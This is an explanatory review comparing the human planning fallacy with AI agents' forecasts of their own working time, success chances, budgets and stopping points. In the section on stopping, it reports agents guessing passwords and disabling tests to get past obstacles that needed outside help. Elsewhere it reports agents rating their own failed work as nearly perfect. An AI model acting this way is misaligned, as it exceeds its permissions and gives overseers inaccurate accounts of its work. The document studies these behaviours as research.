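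## The planning fallacy and agents' forecasts of their own working time

Forecasts of working time are easier to score than a search for evidence, because they can be compared directly with the time taken. The best-known human error in such forecasts is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. The strongest agents mostly overestimate how long they will take.

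### How far people fall short

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave scientists and writers as examples of the planning fallacy, because they keep underestimating how long their projects will take even after missing many schedules. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the error in 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a final-year thesis. An interviewer asked each student by telephone when the thesis would be ready, and the course coordinator recorded when it arrived.

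The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, so the average forecast was 61% of the average actual time. About 30% finished by their best-estimate date. When they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished by then. These averages leave out four students who had not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

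Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. A forecaster can therefore be badly biased but good at telling long tasks from short ones.

The definition also requires people to know that similar tasks took longer than expected. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. *Backward planning*, a later article on how to make such forecasts more realistic, includes the same requirement. A beginner who underestimates how long a first thesis will take doesn't meet the definition, because they have no record of overruns to ignore.

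In 2003, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman widened the term to include underestimating a plan's costs and risks and overestimating its benefits. In 1957, for example, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected it to open in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million. The experiments on agents described here concern time. An agent's forecasts of its success and spending need separate tests, because a project can finish on time and still cost twice its budget.

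### Proposed causes in people

Kahneman and Tversky attribute the planning fallacy to the "internal approach", now better known as the inside view. Forecasters who take this view work through the steps of the particular task instead of asking how long similar projects usually take, which is the outside view. The inside view produces short estimates because a plan lists the steps but leaves out most of what could delay them. If ten independent problems could each delay a building project, and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though no single problem looks likely enough to plan for.

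Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they forecast, and the students talked mainly about how the task would go. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences with their forecast. Recalling the past without making that connection seems not to be enough. In a study cited by Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008) in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, people who wrote down past experiences were still too optimistic. Breaking the task into parts and listing possible surprises also did not remove the bias.

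People may disregard how long past tasks took because they attribute the delays to one-off causes. Someone who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from relatives will see no reason to expect the same this weekend, when no relatives are coming. Another proposed explanation is selective memory, in which people remember past tasks as shorter than they were and so underestimate the next one even when they do look back. A timesheet would correct this error, but only for people who consult it.

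Wanting to finish early can also make people's forecasts too optimistic. In one experiment, people who could earn more by finishing quickly predicted that folding an origami figure would take them 6.7 minutes on average, and those on a fixed payment predicted 10.1, but both groups took 9.8. Similarly, taxpayers who expected a refund filed about 12 days later than they predicted, compared with 4 days for those who did not expect one. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that optimism can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because believing that little work remains is pleasant.

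A final proposed explanation is self-presentation, in which people name an early date to look capable or to win approval for a project. Promoters of large public works have an obvious reason to do this. But Kahneman and Tversky point out that people often underestimate how long a task will take even when underestimating brings a penalty, so self-presentation cannot be the whole explanation.

People sometimes overestimate how long a task will take. A 2005 review by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie, partly reproduced by Brunnermeier and colleagues, reports that outside observers overestimated the time Buehler's participants would need by about 31%. People also overestimate the time they need for very short tasks of their own. Students thought that buying a stamp, which took about 40 seconds, would take 2.7 times as long as it did, and sorting a deck of cards about 3.5 times as long. For tasks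 of around ten minutes, the errors were smaller and went in both directions.

### Forecasts of tasks that take seconds

The planning-fallacy test in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark checks whether a model updates an estimate in response to past overruns. The model does not forecast its own work, and nobody carries out the plan, so the estimate cannot be compared with an actual outcome. The test covers one proposed cause of the fallacy, neglect of past results. A model could raise every estimate when a prompt mentions overruns and still underestimate how long its own tasks will take when the prompt doesn't mention them. The test could also count a model as biased if it barely changes its estimate because it had already allowed for delays.

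*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compares models' estimates of how long a task would take them, made before they started, with the time they actually took. The 68 tasks included writing a "hello world" program, implementing a search-pattern engine, summarising documents and solving logic puzzles. Most took between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Mean of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation of estimate with actual time |
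|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | Not significant |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | Not significant |

The two OpenAI models gave estimates several times too long, but the two small open models underestimated more than half of their tasks. The small models' mean ratios of estimated to actual time are still above 1 because a few estimates were far too long. The paper's abstract mentions only overestimation, by a factor of 4 to 7. Its appendix calls Qwen3-8B's ratio of 0.78 an overestimate, but a ratio below 1 is an underestimate.

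OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.79 times the actual duration for easy tasks, 0.69 times for hard ones and 0.39 times for very hard ones. Its estimates varied less than its runtimes, so it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

A model's speed also affects these ratios. When Garikaparthi asked models how long a finished task had taken, GPT-4o answered 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, GPT-5 answered 32 for tasks that took 19, and OLMo3-7B answered 30 for tasks that took 27. The answers vary much less than the runtimes, so OLMo3-7B looks accurate here largely because it was slow.

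Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take them longer. GPT-5 chose correctly on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner, which suggests that it judged time by apparent difficulty. This evidence is weaker than it looks because several pairs differed by less than a second, and because the paper gives only one set of durations for each pair, although it tested four models with different speeds.

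### Forecasts by agents on longer tasks

Forecasts matter more when an agent may work for minutes or hours. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office work on a computer and machine-learning research. They asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it. The same agent did the task in a separate session, so that its forecast could not influence how long it worked. It had no time limit, and a timer ran outside its workspace.

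GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI, ran in a harness called Codex. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Average of forecast ÷ runtime | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | About 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
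| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

The average in the table is a geometric mean, so a forecast of twice the runtime and a forecast of half the runtime cancel out. The typical miss counts both as errors by a factor of 2. An agent that forecast twice the runtime on half its tasks and half the runtime on the others would have an average of 1 and a typical miss of 2. Fable 5.1 is fairly close to this case, since its forecasts scatter widely around a small overestimate. Consistent overestimation accounts for a larger share of Sol's error.

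Each agent did each task only once in this part of the study, so some of the scatter comes from chance differences between runs. Runtime also depends on the speed of the provider's computers, which may change even if the model does not.

### Separating constant bias from insensitivity to length

A forecaster can be wrong by the same factor every time, or can give similar answers to short and long tasks. To tell these errors apart, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit a straight line to the logarithms:

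log *F* = *α* + *β* log *T* + *ε*

Here *F* is the forecast, *T* is the runtime and *ε* is the remaining error. The slope *β* is 1 if forecasts grow in proportion to runtime and 0 if they do not depend on it. Three invented agents illustrate the difference, with all times in minutes.

| Actual runtime | Forecast by agent A | Forecast by agent B | Forecast by agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
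| 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 160 | 20 | 40 |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of forecast ÷ runtime | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Agent C's slope is ln(40 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(80 ÷ 5) = 1.39 ÷ 2.77 = 0.5. Agent A has a constant bias, so anyone who knows about it can correct its forecasts by halving them. Agent B has no bias on average, but its forecasts are useless for scheduling, and no single correction factor would help.

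The real slopes were 0.89 for Sol and Fable 5.1 and 1.12 for Astra. With a slope of 0.89, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast 10^0.89, or about 7.8, times as long. These agents therefore distinguish short tasks from long ones quite well. Most of Sol's bias is overestimation by a roughly constant factor of 3, so dividing its forecasts by 3 would remove most of the bias but leave a good deal of scatter.

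The slope also helps in comparing agents with people, who tend to overestimate very short tasks too. Half of the agents' tasks took less than about ten minutes, and students overestimated by 30% how long they would need to proofread an essay, which took 11.5 minutes. The agents' average overestimate of 1.3 or 1.4 times is therefore not clearly the reverse of human behaviour on tasks of that length.

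Longer tasks give a better contrast with people. Students who built a computer stand predicted 48 minutes and took 76, a ratio of predicted to actual time of 0.63. If each agent's average ratio applies at its median runtime, the slopes imply that the ratio for a two-hour task would be about 1.0 for Fable 5.1, 1.9 for Astra and 2.2 for Sol. This rough extrapolation, from a study with no human participants, suggests that all three agents differ from people on tasks of this length, but that only Astra and Sol overestimate.

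The thesis study is harder to compare with these results because students forecast the calendar date on which they would finish, and other courses, illness and leisure could delay them. An agent usually works without such interruptions.

### Durations learned from human text

A model's training text contains many statements about how long work takes, and most of them presumably describe people. A model that repeated these durations would overestimate its own time whenever it worked faster than a person.

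Garikaparthi's tests with tools provide some support for this explanation. GPT-5 and GPT-4o each estimated how long six programming tasks would take and then attempted them. Multiplying the published ratios by the runtimes gives approximate values for these estimates.

| Task | GPT-5's estimate | GPT-5's runtime | GPT-4o's estimate | GPT-4o's runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing page | 6 minutes | 53 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 8 seconds |
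| Debugging | 7 minutes | 44 seconds | 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Data analysis | 4 minutes | 41 seconds | 4 minutes | 616 seconds |
| Command-line tool | 10 minutes | 75 seconds | 8 minutes | 615 seconds |
| Refactoring | 8 minutes | 67 seconds | 5 minutes | 609 seconds |
| Test suite | 25 minutes | 57 seconds | 20 minutes | 611 seconds |

On the last four tasks, the two models gave similar estimates, although GPT-4o ran about ten times as long as the other model. Both seem to have judged the size of the job on a common scale that had little to do with their own runtimes. GPT-4o's four long runs all ended just after ten minutes, which suggests that a time limit stopped them. Its apparent underestimates on three of those runs are therefore weak evidence of how it forecasts.

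In a preliminary study of 4,100 fresh sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that two models' time estimates depended on whose time they were asked about, which should not happen if the models only repeated human durations. They asked Sol and Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Both models also forecast slightly less time for themselves than for a frontier AI agent. By comparison, replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%.

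The models therefore do not simply give human durations as their own, but the gap between the two forecasts depended on the length of the task. The models forecast about the same time for themselves as for a person on short tasks, and roughly a tenth of the time they forecast for a person on long ones. In an extreme case, Fable 5 forecast that rebuilding the software LuaJIT would take it 480 minutes and a human 240,000. In the preliminary studies, forecasts also exceeded the actual runtime most on short tasks.

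A model may start from the time a human would need and shorten it too little, especially for short tasks. This could explain these results, but nobody has observed the process directly. Researchers could test it by putting different human times for the same task in the prompt and checking whether the model's forecast of its own time changes in proportion.

Forecasts of human working time are separate from agents' forecasts of their own. BRIDGE, a method that Fengyuan Liu and colleagues published in 2026, uses models' performance on a task to predict how long people need for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. An agent may take one hour to finish a task that takes people sixteen, so its runtime cannot be used to check an estimate of human working time.

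### No access to its own speed

The tokens a model receives don't show how many seconds each one takes to produce. The same 200 tokens of code may take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. Even a model that could predict exactly what it was going to write would have to estimate how long that would take.

As expected, GPT-5 overestimated its working time less when it reasoned more. Its median estimate was 7.78 times the actual duration at the lowest effort setting and 3.78 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer runs, which happened to bring the actual durations closer to the model's human-scale estimates.

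Garikaparthi draws a similar conclusion from Qwen3-8B, whose median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59 in thinking mode, and argues that the model's estimates leave out the time its reasoning takes. However, the estimates seem to include much of that time. Thinking produced three to five times as many tokens and took proportionally longer, so the ratio would have fallen to between 0.16 and 0.26 if the estimates had stayed the same. The estimates must therefore have grown by very roughly two to four times.

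Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs on 23 tasks had taken, giving them less information in each of five conditions. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. They remained close when the researchers removed this tool, then all tools, and then supplied only a reconstructed transcript. When the last condition also removed timestamps and other cues about time, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38, and Astra's and Fable 5.1's rose to a factor of about 2.6.

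Agents can therefore work out elapsed time from file dates, test reports and similar records. Without such records they have little evidence of elapsed time, and in the last condition Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers. Most of Astra's and Sol's error came from science questions, where an agent mostly just thinks. Excluding these questions, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable 5.1.

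The last condition also removed the model's encrypted reasoning. Long reasoning suggests that much time has passed, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from removing the timestamps. The ability to recall a finished run also does not help with a forecast, because the run being forecast has no log yet.

Agents' ignorance of their own speed explains why their forecasts are inaccurate, but not why most are too long, since an agent with no information about its speed could just as easily guess too short. Human durations in the training text would explain the overestimates, so the two explanations together account for the forecasts better than either does alone.

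### A pull towards a typical value

An agent may also give much the same forecast for every task, which will be too long if most of its tasks are short. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found this in an early study on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both forecast about an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, but GPT-5.5 took only 17.5 minutes and overestimated by a factor of about 4. The slopes were 0.24 and 0.19, so a task that took ten times as long received a forecast less than twice as long.

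Even a good forecaster can produce a low slope. If every task in a set needs about an hour and the runtimes differ only by luck, the best forecast is one hour for every task, which gives a slope of 0. Kahneman and Tversky recommend keeping forecasts closer to the average for their class when outcomes are less predictable. ProgramBench tasks are all of one type, so part of the low slope may come from variation that no forecaster could have predicted.

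The later study found slopes near 1, but it used both much more varied tasks and newer models, so it does not show which change mattered. Either way, a pull towards a typical value cannot explain why current agents overestimate across the 222 tasks, though it remains a plausible explanation for small models such as OLMo3-7B.

### Stopping early

If an agent stops before it has finished a task, its forecast of the working time will look too long. On ProgramBench, Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the task, while Anthropic's Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes. Opus 5 also scored higher (96.8% against 82.0%). Some of Sol's forecasts may have been reasonable estimates of the time a complete solution would need.

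A preliminary analysis from August 2026 tested whether early stopping was the main cause of the overestimate by keeping only the runs that scored at least 95%. The overestimate stayed the same or grew, when it should have shrunk if early stopping were the main cause. Fable 5 overestimated its working time by a factor of 3.1 on its 124 successful tasks, and Sol by a factor of 9.9 on its 136.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because agents succeed more often on easy tasks, which tend to be short, and short tasks had the largest overestimates. The earlier set also had 60 questions from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, while the final version had 28. This may help explain why Sol's figure was so much higher than the factor of about 3 in the later results. The analysis still shows that unfinished work cannot explain most of the overestimation.

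### Which human causes could apply to a model

There is some evidence that models take the inside view. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for reasons, the models explained forecasts of their own working time by listing the technical steps. When explaining forecasts for a human professional, they sometimes named the person who had originally done the work. People who list steps tend to underestimate because they leave out delays. A model may leave out the same delays and still overestimate if it assigns each step the time a person would need.

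Giving agents more detail about a task did not make their forecasts consistently more accurate either. In another preliminary study, the researchers gave Sol and Opus 5 the task prompt alone, then added the documentation, and then a working environment to explore. Sol's forecasts, which were already too long, became longer with each addition.

Selective memory does not apply in the same way, since an agent in a fresh session has no memories of earlier runs to distort or explain away. It may have learned from records of other agents' work during training, but it has no record of its own late projects. Its forecasts therefore cannot meet the full definition of the planning fallacy or exactly reverse it, although they err in the opposite direction.

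Wishful thinking is easier to rule out than self-presentation as an explanation for the agents' forecasts. The students wanted to be finished and the origami folders wanted the bonus, but the agents' prompts offered no reward for speed, and the agents had nothing else to do afterwards. Self-presentation could come from preference training. Raters may favour a cautious estimate that makes the eventual result look quick, or a short one that sounds capable, and they usually cannot check it against the actual time taken. None of the experiments on agents' forecasts varied this training, so its effect on the forecasts is unknown.

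The closest human parallel may be an observer predicting how long someone else's work will take. Observers know little about the other person's plans, so they rely on what they know about similar work, and they overestimate the time. A model likewise knows how long such tasks usually take, but mostly when people do them. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, it has the wrong reference class, the group of past cases to which a forecaster compares the present one.

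One remedy is to give the agent a record of its own runtimes. Garikaparthi tried a minimal version by telling GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task. GPT-5 overestimated by an average factor of 13.2 on five tasks before this feedback and 2.3 on five others afterwards. Because the two sets of tasks differed, the feedback may not explain all of the improvement, and individual forecasts were still wrong by factors of 2 to 4. Garikaparthi recommends that developers log the actual durations of each type of task and look them up. Such a log would also allow a stricter test of the planning fallacy, because researchers could check whether an agent still forecasts too little time after seeing that similar tasks took longer.

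## Overconfidence about success, cost and when to stop

An agent can overestimate how long a task will take and still be too optimistic about the result. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's time forecasts were too long, yet it gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that had scored below 50%. A long time forecast therefore doesn't show that an agent is cautious in general, and evaluators need to test its expectations of time and success separately.

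### Overconfidence and discrimination

Overconfidence is the amount by which the average stated probability of success exceeds the actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to rate the tasks one will solve above the tasks one will not. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task was rated higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as two invented models illustrate.

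| Task | Result for both models | Model A's rating | Model B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | Solved | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | Not solved | 85% | 60% |
| 4 | Not solved | 80% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | | 37.5 points | 0 |
| AUROC | | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A is badly overconfident, but a user who knew its record could assign it only the tasks it rates at 90% or more. Subtracting 37.5 points from every rating would correct the average without changing the AUROC. Model B's average rating is correct, but its ratings are useless for choosing tasks, and shifting them all by a fixed amount would not help.

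### Confidence before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured in-advance confidence, the probability of success that a model states before it attempts a task. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake.

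Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve (an AUROC above 0.5). Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, and their AUROC seemed to improve too. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several of them had higher AUROCs than most of the Claude models. The researchers had to turn reasoning off because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a probability, so these results don't show how well a model predicts its success when it can reason first.

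In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each of which the model could accept or decline. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code lost $1. The model could see all earlier contracts and their results, and was instructed to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that none had, arranged in all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each contract had an even chance of being solvable. Accepting every contract or declining every contract earns nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones earns an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

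By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout and made almost no profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Their AUROC improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from declining more of the contracts they had rated unlikely to succeed. All the models remained somewhat overconfident, since their average stated probabilities of success stayed above 50% even though they could not do half of the tasks.

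### Sensible choices from bad estimates

Poor profits could come from bad estimates or from bad decisions based on good estimates. If a contract succeeds with probability *p*, accepting it earns on average

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = (2*p* − 1) dollars

so someone who cares only about average profit should accept whenever *p* is above 50%. A model that states 80% expects to gain 60 cents, and accepting is the right choice on that estimate. If its real chance is 50%, it will gain nothing on average.

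Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much it had earned so far and looked in each group for a probability that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. They were above 50%, which indicates risk aversion. A threshold of 70%, for example, means that losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Decision thresholds also explain how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decline many more contracts after lowering its stated probabilities only a little. The choices were roughly rational given the stated probabilities, so the error was mainly in the probability estimates.

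The experiment may make the models look more consistent than they are. Each reply gave the probability just before the decision, so the models may have based the decision on the number they had just written. The result does not show that a model would use the same estimate if it were not asked to state one. The formula used by Barkan and colleagues guarantees that each model's implied utility rises with its profit, for any threshold between 0% and 100%. They count this rise as evidence of rationality, but the evidence comes from how consistently the models kept to their thresholds.

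### Confidence during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported fault in a software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned about the task. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC at first, but their confidence later rose on tasks they failed too. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

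*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made before and after the work on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A separate session of the same model made each estimate. Before the work, it could read the project but not run any code. Afterwards, it also saw the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a third version, its prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before estimating.

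| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 points, AUROC 0.62 | +39 points, AUROC 0.58 | +26 points, AUROC 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 points, AUROC 0.53 | +55 points, AUROC 0.51 | +40 points, AUROC 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 points, AUROC 0.64 | +34 points, AUROC 0.55 | +20 points, AUROC 0.64 |

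All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work, when they had less information, than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, a model raised its estimated chance of success from 45% to 82% after seeing a patch that failed. However, none of the before-and-after differences in AUROC is statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the patch did not noticeably help.

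The search for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model, but not always usefully. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for correct patches and 12 for incorrect ones, so correcting its estimates for their known bias would work as well. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, as a good review should, though with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

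Models favouring their own work does not explain the overconfidence either. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence in success fell over the course of a run. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger on runs that succeeded, so it did not predict failure. Barkan and colleagues had earlier found rising confidence in Claude Sonnet models, but they had the working agent rate its own progress. Kaddour and colleagues used a separate session, with a prompt that asked about signs of confusion. The prompt's wording may account for some of the difference, as may the different models and tasks.

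### Agents' scores for their own work

In August 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reported how agents scored their own programs on ProgramBench. Before stopping, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score from 0 to 100, estimated from their "own sense of effort". Both rated themselves about 20% too high on average, and their scores had little relation to how well they did on each task.

The researchers then tested newer models and asked "How well did you do?" in a separate message after the run. Sol again rated itself too high. Opus 5 mostly rated itself too low, typically by more than 10%. It gave itself 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

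A commenter objected that both the model and the question had changed between the two results for Opus. Asking afterwards how the work went may imply that it went badly, which could lower the score. The commenter also found the earlier wording ambiguous, since "sense of effort" could mean how hard the agent had tried. The researchers agreed that asking before the agent stops might produce higher scores, and said they would test this.

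The later wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Sol answered the same question and still rated itself too high. Opus 5's high real scores probably matter as well, because they left it little room to overrate itself and a lot of room to underrate itself. Both agents gave themselves about 70% for rebuilding the PHP programming language, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Opus 5 may therefore be giving similar scores to good and bad work instead of being modest in general.

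### Too little budget, too much time

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can forecast how much of a budget they will use. Five models first worked through tasks with no budget limit. The researchers then replayed each record turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible. The budget was in tokens for box-pushing puzzles, search questions and software repairs, and in money, weeks and storage space for a simulated warehouse.

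In all 20 combinations of model and setting, ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high. Even in the best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse setting, the ranges contained the true figure only 50.2% of the time. In failed runs, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

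Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the model's first estimate of "impossible" would save 28 to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The agents had not made these estimates while they worked, so they were not ignoring their own warnings when they continued. A harness could prompt the agent for such estimates during the run, but this would also use tokens.

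These findings may seem to contradict the overestimates of working time, but tokens and minutes are different quantities. For an agent that mostly generates text,

working time ≈ tokens ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools

In an invented example with no waiting, an agent forecasts that a task will take 6,000 tokens and 10 minutes, which implies a speed of 10 tokens per second. It actually writes 12,000 tokens at 60 per second and finishes in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Its token forecast was half the actual number, and its time forecast was three times the actual time. An agent could easily make both errors if it bases its time forecasts on human work and does not know its own speed. Nobody has yet confirmed this by asking the same agents to forecast both tokens and time for the same tasks.

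### Sunk cost or an unrecognised dead end

An agent that keeps working on a hopeless task resembles a person who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The person's error is called the sunk-cost effect, and it is an error because the money is gone whether they stay or leave. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists other explanations for such persistence in people, including a feeling that the project is nearly finished and personal responsibility for having chosen it. An agent may also persist because it has not recognised that the task is hopeless, in which case the work it has already done is not the reason it continues.

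Language models show little sign of a sunk-cost effect on the standard human test. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120B classic sunk-cost stories and new ones with the same structure, sometimes naming the effect in the prompt. Earlier spending had no effect on the model's choices in any version, whereas it raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points. However, the study tested only one model, and that model was only reading about an investment.

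Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, instead put the earlier work into the agent's own record. The agents searched small collections of invented documents for an answer. Some began with a record of ten steps along a dead end, others with a neutral record of the same length and form. Ten fruitless steps should, if anything, make an agent more likely to switch to a productive line of search. In eight of the nine models tested, agents with the dead-end record were between 0 and 17 percentage points less likely to switch than those with the neutral record, and in Qwen3-Next they were 63.5 points less likely.

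This persistence resembles the sunk cost effect, which in people is thought to come from feeling responsible for their own choices. In the agents, it seems to come from the content of the record. Describing the same steps as someone else's work made no detectable difference, and it should have if responsibility were the cause.

One possible mechanism is copying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to write a tool call after seeing it fail. Before the failure, a model's most likely output never matched the failed call exactly, but afterwards it did on 19% of items. The study attributes 83% of the effect to the surface form of the call, which suggests that the model is continuing a pattern in the text and may not have misunderstood the error. A clearer error message would not solve this. Deleting the failed call doesn't help either if the model always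 picks its most likely output, because it then gets the same input that led to the mistake.

Agents also keep trying after they have clear evidence that they can't succeed without help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as read-only source files. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent collected enough evidence to establish that it needed outside help, on average by about the eighth step. It then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests, and every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had collected enough evidence.

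When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for asking a human for help and told them to use it for such problems, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34% to 6.7%. The agents had already been free to stop and report that they could not verify their work. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, even without the tool. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards completed tasks, but they did not vary the training to test this. They counted an agent as having "enough evidence" when the tool outputs met their criteria, so an agent could have the evidence in its context without having drawn the conclusion.

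Agents' runs often become unrecoverable before there is any visible sign of trouble. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks, mostly by models from 2025. The decisive error typically came at step 7, the run could no longer be saved by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. In 82% of the failed runs, the agent kept going after recovery was no longer possible. Trying to fix the wrong problem accounted for 39% of the wasted steps.

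Zhao and colleagues also had a separate model judge from the beginning of each run whether it was already lost. Even when given the task's requirements, the model caught only 28.8% of the lost runs. It had done none of the work itself, so sunk cost cannot explain its misses. These misses suggest that failure to recognise a dead end explains much of the persistence when errors are hidden. When the obstacle is visible, copying and the instruction to finish the task are more plausible causes. None of these experiments with working agents varied the amount already spent while keeping the evidence about the task the same, so a smaller sunk-cost effect remains possible.

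### People and models on the same questions

These studies of coding agents have no human baseline, and Barkan and colleagues note that paying people to attempt long coding tasks would be expensive. They describe a 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues that gave people and models the same trivia questions and the same hand-drawn pictures to interpret. The models usually did about as well as people or better on both the accuracy of their predictions and their discrimination. On such questions, models seem to know their limits at least as well as people do.

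Chenjun Xu and colleagues compared models' confidence before answering multiple-choice questions with findings from human psychology. The models' calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, depended less on question difficulty than people's does. Both studies found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

Neither study shows how programmers would rate their chances on the agents' tasks. It would also be useful to ask the models for a count, because Gigerenzer's participants were overconfident about single answers but estimated almost exactly how many of 50 they had got right. The models with nine contracts gave a probability for each task, but nobody asked them to estimate how many of the nine they would solve.

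### Training agents to predict failure

Some of this ability is easy to train. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the box-pushing puzzles, its accuracy in predicting whether a task was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Forecasting the remaining budget was harder, and even after further training the model's ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

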